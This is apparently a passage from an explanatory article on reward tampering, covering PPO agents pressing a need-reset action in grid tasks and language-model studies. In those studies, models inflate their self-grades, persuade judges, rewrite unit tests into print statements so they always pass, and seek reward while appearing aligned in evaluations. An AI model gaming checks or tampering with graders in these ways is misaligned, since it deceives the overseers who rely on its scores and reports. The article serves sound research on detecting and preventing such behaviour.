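In DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without the reset, and 2 of 80 did with it. In KeyCorridor, the effect was larger than Metoyer had predicted (6 of 20).

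With normalisation and the task reward alone, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. The need-based reward raised this to 20 at the slower growth rate, but adding the reset lowered it to 1. A satisfaction signal that the agent could reset was therefore worse than no signal. KeyCorridor fits this too, since the task reward alone solved it in all 20 runs. Without normalisation, the task reward alone never solved DoorKey, so the number of solved runs could not fall any lower.

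Unlike Olds's rats, which pressed their pedal compulsively, these agents did not press the reset compulsively. An agent choosing randomly among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. With normalisation, the trained DoorKey agents pressed it on 6% of steps when needs grew slowly and 27% when they grew faster. Without normalisation, they pressed it on 10% and 19% of steps, respectively. In the slow setting without normalisation, agents for which the reset action did nothing still chose it on 8% of steps.

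Their choices remained close to random overall. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and its maximum for seven actions is 1.946. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it. The key was picked up in 73% to 92% of their episodes, but only 14% to 17% got as far as an open door, and most ran almost to the time limit. All 80 runs averaged more than five presses per episode, Metoyer's threshold for an agent stuck in a loop. But a random agent would press about 91 times in 640 steps, so exceeding the threshold mainly reflects the length of the episodes.

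Metoyer therefore says that PPO fails to learn the task, that its choices stay diffuse, and that it adjusts how often it presses according to how fast the needs grow. This is a safer summary than saying that PPO learns to tamper. The preprint's term "wireheading" still fits in the broad sense, because the presses did raise the observed reward. When Metoyer reran the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the maximum need-based return, but their total return was less than half that of the best successful routes.

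An incentive to tamper would lead a better learner to tamper more reliably. That is the case in the tomato task, where the bucket brought the most observed reward. In DoorKey, however, a better learner would press once or twice and then walk to the goal. The cap removed the incentive to neglect the task, as its advocates promise, but it did not ensure that PPO would learn the task.

### Why PPO might fail

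Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts almost at random presses the reset every few steps, so its needs stay low and it already collects nearly all of the 0.75. It has little left to learn from the need-based reward beyond when to press. Rewards for reaching the goal are too rare to outweigh the frequent small rewards for relief.

If 2% of episodes succeed and each lasts 635 steps, the agent reaches the goal about once in 32,000 steps. PPO calculates each update from 512 steps, during which a random agent presses the reset about 73 times. In an update without a success, normalisation can enlarge tiny differences in relief until they have as much influence as a large reward. But normalisation can't be the whole cause, because all 40 DoorKey runs with the reset also failed without normalisation.

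The reset also weakens the hints that the need-based reward gives. At the start of an episode, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and earns about 0.25. With slow growth, the same need is about 0.044 seven steps after a press, and picking up the key then earns 0.002. These hints seem to matter more than the growth of the needs. In DoorKey without the reset, agents whose needs never grew back first solved the task after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 at a growth rate of 1/160.

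An agent that keeps pressing therefore has little besides the task reward to learn from. This may be enough to explain the failures without normalisation, where agents with only the task reward also failed. With normalisation, however, agents with the reset did much worse than agents with only the task reward, so the frequent presses must have done some further harm.

The training records at least rule out the explanation that the agents first learned the task and then abandoned it for the reset. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 runs with the reset reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps, and 77 of these went on to fail. Only seven of the 77 (9%) had partly learned the task before their success rate fell, whereas Metoyer had predicted at least 20%. In the two-situation example, by contrast, the learner had already mastered the work when the value of covering the sensor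 overtook the value of working.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a fee from the reward for every press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation.

| Fee per press | Runs solved | Steps on which the agent pressed | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

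In the simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the fee exceeds 0.0114. That grid leaves out the need for new views, so the threshold may be higher in the real task. At a fee of 0.01, the best policy presses the reset once at the start and then goes to the goal, whereas PPO kept pressing throughout long episodes and usually failed. At that fee, the fees for pressing at random for a whole episode would total about 0.91. This is more than the relief could be worth, but it was too little to change the outcome in most runs. At a fee of 0.1, the total would be 9.1.

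At a fee of 0.1, PPO solved the task in all 20 runs, although Metoyer had predicted that it would keep tampering and solve it in only 3. In seven of the runs, it still pressed at least once per episode on average. It also learned more slowly than agents without the reset, with an average success rate over training of 60%, compared with their 90%. A designer would need a fee somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but no run tested the values in between.

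This penalty was easy to apply because tampering consisted of a single known action. Designers who don't know every way of tampering would need a detector, and the agent in the world of movable blocks learned to tamper in ways that its detector missed.

### Farming the same reward again

An agent can also exploit a need-based reward without resetting anything, for instance by dropping the key and picking it up again. Metoyer calls this farming. It is a form of reward gaming, since the program records the pick-ups correctly. In an example from the 1990s, a learner riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting rewards forever.

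Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this type to the form of the added reward. They proved that adding the change in any function $\Phi$ of the state leaves the best policy unchanged. With discounting, the change has to be written as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If $\Phi$ is the negative of the drive, the need-based reward equals this discounted change minus $(1-\gamma)$ times the new drive. It is therefore almost neutral, with a slight penalty for staying in need.

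Farming such a reward gains nothing in the long run, because the need has to grow again before each pick-up can relieve it. PPO sometimes farmed it anyway. In DoorKey with normalisation and no reset, none of 20 runs farmed when the need grew at a rate of 1/160, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The 9 runs that farmed at 1/40 were the ones in the main comparison that failed to solve the task without the reset.

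Farming agents did very badly, with a need-based return between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode at a growth rate of 1/20. They kept the need to pick things up low while the other two needs rose to nearly 1, so the final drive was around 2 and the return about 0.75 − 2 = −1.25. On 35 of 200 layouts, needs grew so fast at this rate that even the shortest route to the goal earned no more than 0.75. Dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way raised the return above 0.75 on every layout, so a single repetition is not always a mistake.

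The cap did seem to help when normalisation was off. No run farmed the capped reward in that setting, including 60 runs at a growth rate of 1/40. When Metoyer replaced the capped reward with an uncapped, fixed bonus for every event, all 20 runs farmed the bonus. They averaged about 297 pick-ups and a bonus return of 77 per episode. In KeyCorridor, agents with the capped reward picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them stopped, and every run solved the task.

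### Failed predictions and limits

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis was a formula that predicted farming from the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the bonus. It implied that lowering the discount factor to 0.95 would leave at most 2 farmers in 10 runs, but 7 farmed, as many as before. Another was that farming takes hold before the agent first finds the goal. If so, starting agents in the goal room early in training should have left at most 4 farmers in 20 runs, but 10 farmed, compared with 9 without this help. These failures are also a reason to be cautious about the explanation of the reset results, which has not been tested.

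Readers can't verify when Metoyer fixed the predictions, because the times are self-reported. This matters little for the main comparison, where the gap between 2 and 71 solved runs doesn't depend on the choice of statistical test.

How far the result extends is much less certain, because it comes from one learning algorithm in two small tasks, with almost the same settings throughout. The entropy bonus, which rewards PPO for keeping its choices varied, is the most important untested setting because the failed policies were nearly random. During training, the program also failed to register door openings in the first episode of each of 16 parallel environments, and pick-ups and door openings on the last step of every episode. The cap still holds, but the effect of these omissions on learning is unknown.

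## Does the same failure appear in language models trained by reinforcement?

Developers also use PPO, the algorithm that failed in the reset experiment, and related policy gradient methods to train large language models. The prompt is the situation, each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes is an action, and a program, a person or another model scores the response. These algorithms are model-free, since they only make the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. But the language model has already learned from a vast amount of text about code, tests and graders, whereas the network in the reset experiment started with no information about keys or doors.

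This knowledge changes how a learner can discover tampering. Suppose a tampering command takes ten tokens and the model has 100,000 tokens to choose from. A learner exploring at random would produce the command about once in $10^{50}$ attempts. A model trained on a lot of code may write it in its first few attempts, and the updates can then reinforce it. The model may also plan internally, as the Sokoban network did.

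### A model that sets its own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting first give a condition under which tampering always earns more reward than doing the task. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action, available in every state, always yields an observed reward of 1. Actions that affect the observation only through the state of the world yield an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1.

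Taking the tampering action forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which no policy can exceed. Doing the task for one step brings at most $r_{\text{task}}$, followed at best by the maximum reward at every later step. The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0.$$

The discount factor cancels out because tampering here takes no time and carries no penalty. The assumptions are strong, and the cleaning robot, for example, doesn't meet them because it earns the same reward for a clean floor as for a covered lens.

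A language model that grades its own answers comes much closer to meeting the condition. If the grade is its reward, the model can get the maximum by giving itself a 1, however bad the answer is. Africa and Ting tested this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Africa and Ting scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. They trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds, using a moving average of rewards as the baseline.

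| Version | Model grades itself | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score |
| Honest | yes | external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade versions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade version quickly rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control version, both were about 0.20.

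Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the Selfgrade version and 0.55 in the Honest version. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade version. In the Honest version, it was close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic.

Decoupling the grade from the reward therefore removed about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. In the Honest version, the reward for an answer doesn't depend on the grade that follows it, so the average direct update to the grade is zero, as with decoupled feedback. This removes the incentive to inflate grades, but it doesn't correct any overconfidence the model started with. Part of the remaining 0.55 may also come from the scoring method, since a good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score. Even when trained directly on ROUGE, Llama scored only about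 0.20.

Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worse on summaries because the task is ambiguous, which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive. A simpler explanation is that grades can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20.

They also found that Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right. They suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add together, but the Selfgrade version does not reward accuracy. Mistral more likely kept an ability it already had, because once all its grades are near 1, the reward matches the baseline and the updates almost stop.

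This is input tampering because the model falsifies the grade that determines its reward, even though the designers gave it control of that grade. The model needed little prior knowledge to learn this, since a high grade is an ordinary output that it will soon produce by chance, and reinforcement then makes high grades more frequent. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it, but they did not test this.

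### Influencing a separate judge

Models can also learn to influence an evaluator's verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model according to an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy improved at first. When the researchers kept training well past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to incorrect solutions. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

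The late onset suggests trial and error. This was tampering if the wrong solutions contained text that persuaded the evaluator to accept them, because such text falsifies its judgement. If the evaluator merely failed to recognise that the solutions were wrong, the model was exploiting a poor measure.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that predict how software environments will respond, warns of a clearer case. A model can insert praise for itself into its prediction to raise the judge's score without predicting any better. This is input tampering, since the praise is there only to influence the judge. The paper proposes basing part of the reward on fixed rules and requiring an exact match wherever there is only one right answer, so that praise doesn't raise the reward there.

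By contrast, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes reward gaming. Its method rewards a model for self-consistency, and models learned to be consistent instead of correct. This can happen even when consistency is measured perfectly, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer is consistent.

Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The language model writes those responses, so it can influence the reward model that will later score it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Alignment Tampering*. They first trained it so that, for certain prompts, its better answers contained the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human judges, chose the better answers. The resulting reward model favoured the version with "AI" in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content,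 although GPT-4.1 itself preferred the version without it in 79.4% of such pairs. Training with PPO then raised the share of responses containing the word from 19% to 100%.

This is reward-function tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. But the researchers had built the link between quality and the keyword into this model, so it did not discover the method by trial and error or from prior knowledge. The keyword also became more common when Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models with no bias towards it to select the best of several responses. Much of the effect therefore doesn't require a corrupted reward model, since any selection for quality will favour a word that appears mainly in good answers.

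### Locking in an early strategy

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, by Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao, tests language models on text versions of the grids designed by Leike and colleagues. The prompt shows the model the grid, its own symbol and the four possible moves, but doesn't explain the goal. Four large models first played without any training on the grids. In the tomato task, GPT-5-mini had an average observed score of 13.3 and a true score of 3.4. Two other models also had higher observed than true scores, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both.

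The gaps suggest that some models used the bucket, but not that they used it to get reward. The prompt didn't mention tomatoes, and the history it showed contained observations and actions but no rewards. A model may have entered the bucket's cell because it misunderstood the symbol. In another grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking mistook a tile that could shut it down for an item to collect, and walked onto it.

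Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but not on the tomato task. Two of the four training grids, the boat race and Absent Supervisor, had a faulty reward. In Absent Supervisor, the agent is punished for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. Both of these grids test reward gaming, so the training results provide no direct evidence about input tampering.

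The training method was GRPO, a policy gradient method that many developers use for language models. It makes several attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$, with return $R_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Attempts with a positive advantage become more probable. Each group here had four attempts. If all four use the same strategy and get the same return, their advantages are zero, and a strategy that none of them tries can't gain anything.

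| Grid and model | Before training: observed / true | After training: observed / true |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 7 billion | −24 / −23 | about 22 / 0 |
| Boat race, 14 billion | −35 / −29 | about 22 / 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 / −56 | about 25 / 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 / −62.5 | about 40 / 25 |

The trained scores for the 7-billion-parameter model in Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs, since the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before training had fully converged. The true scores in the table rose from a very low start, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training fails to improve true performance and can make it worse. Training did create a large gap between the observed and true scores.

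In the boat race, the models learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile. This earns no higher an observed score than completing laps, because arrow tiles alternate with plain ones on this track and an agent enters one every second step either way. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without training on the grid, had an observed score of 24.1 and a true score of 48.4. The trained models found the short loop first, and according to Çağatan and Zhao they never tried full laps, so GRPO had nothing to compare the loop with.

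They tested several possible remedies:

- An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 did not break the lock-in, while a coefficient of 0.1 made the models write incoherent text. The bonus encourages variety in single tokens, but completing a lap requires the agent to keep to a different route for many moves.
- GiGPO, a method that also compares individual actions taken from the same state, made no difference in the two grids where they tried it.
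- A prompt encouraging exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help either.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the lock-in to the models' initial competence, which makes them pursue the nearest reward before they try anything else. The evidence for this is weak. The smallest model began with a score of −50 in Absent Supervisor, which is the total penalty for 50 steps without reaching the goal. Rainbow and A2C had also learned to step back and forth in the original boat race without any knowledge from text, so prior knowledge isn't necessary for the lock-in, though it may speed it up.

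The lock-in also occurred with a correct reward. In a grid where the agent has to reach a goal on an island, the smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it. Entering the water ended the episode and prevented further step penalties, so these attempts scored better than aimless wandering, and trial and error reinforced the mistake.

### Rewriting the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave language models access to the program that calculated their reward. They used GRPO to train Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also tamper with the reward function by overwriting the test function, although the prompt did not encourage them to.

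From the first training step, many attempts included a rewritten test function. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests contained real checks that the model's solution did not pass. After about 10 steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After about 25, they began replacing the checks with print statements, so the tests always passed. Both models followed this pattern in all five runs.

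By the end of training, Phi tampered in 99.9% of attempts on new problems and Llama in 78.9%. When they could not alter the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of these problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without access to the tests.

The first stage, which Wu and Tang call failed hacking, may have been genuine testing. Programmers often write checks for their own solutions, and the models had probably learned this habit from code. On this reading, prior knowledge led the models to the test function, and trial and error found a version that earned reward.

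The formula for GRPO helps explain why the models returned to tampering. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts at a problem gets the full reward and the others all get the same lower reward, each successful attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Each problem had 16 attempts. If only one succeeds, by rewriting the tests, its advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. If eight honest solutions also pass, its advantage falls to $\sqrt{7/9} \approx 0.9$, so honest successes weaken the reinforcement of tampering.

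The experiments fit this. Phi kept solving the easier problems and never returned to tampering, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models return to tampering sooner.

Wu and Tang also tried to suppress tampering during training. They compared the network's activity on sentences about taking shortcuts with its activity on matching honest sentences, and reduced the reward for attempts whose activity resembled that on the shortcut sentences. This lowered the tampering rates to 24.9% for Phi and 15.1% for Llama. A penalty from another language model acting as a judge lowered them to 31.6% and 23.6%. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying a model permission to change its tests is generally simpler. They gave their models this access to study tampering, so the rates don't indicate how often ordinary training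 produces it.

### Tampering without practice

A language model may also tamper in ways that training never directly reinforced. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) reported an early example in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Their models edited files that defined the reward, but the actual training did not use these files, so the edits could not have increased the reward that drove the updates. The models must have drawn on prior knowledge and what they had learned from other tasks.

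*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model of the company's large Opus class on 80 production environments known to be exploitable. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaviour. Reinforcement had taught it to exploit flaws in its training tasks, and it generalised from these to tampering. A learner with a table of values can't generalise in this way. Because the researchers deliberately used flawed environments, the experiment shows what can happen when developers don't prevent reward hacking, but it doesn't measure how common the result is.

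Language models can also act on what they have read about a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points.

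They applied this method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while comparable gaps between other authorities stayed small. In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Whether the documents implied that graders reward honesty affected the late checkpoint's honesty much more than the early one's.

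Following a grader's supposed preference for a coding style is neither tampering nor gaming, and these models learned about the preference from documents, not by trial and error. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish seeking reward from hacking it, since a model might skip difficult tests out of habit without considering the grader. The growth of the gap is still evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce reward optimisers, but it doesn't show that the model would give up its task for reward.
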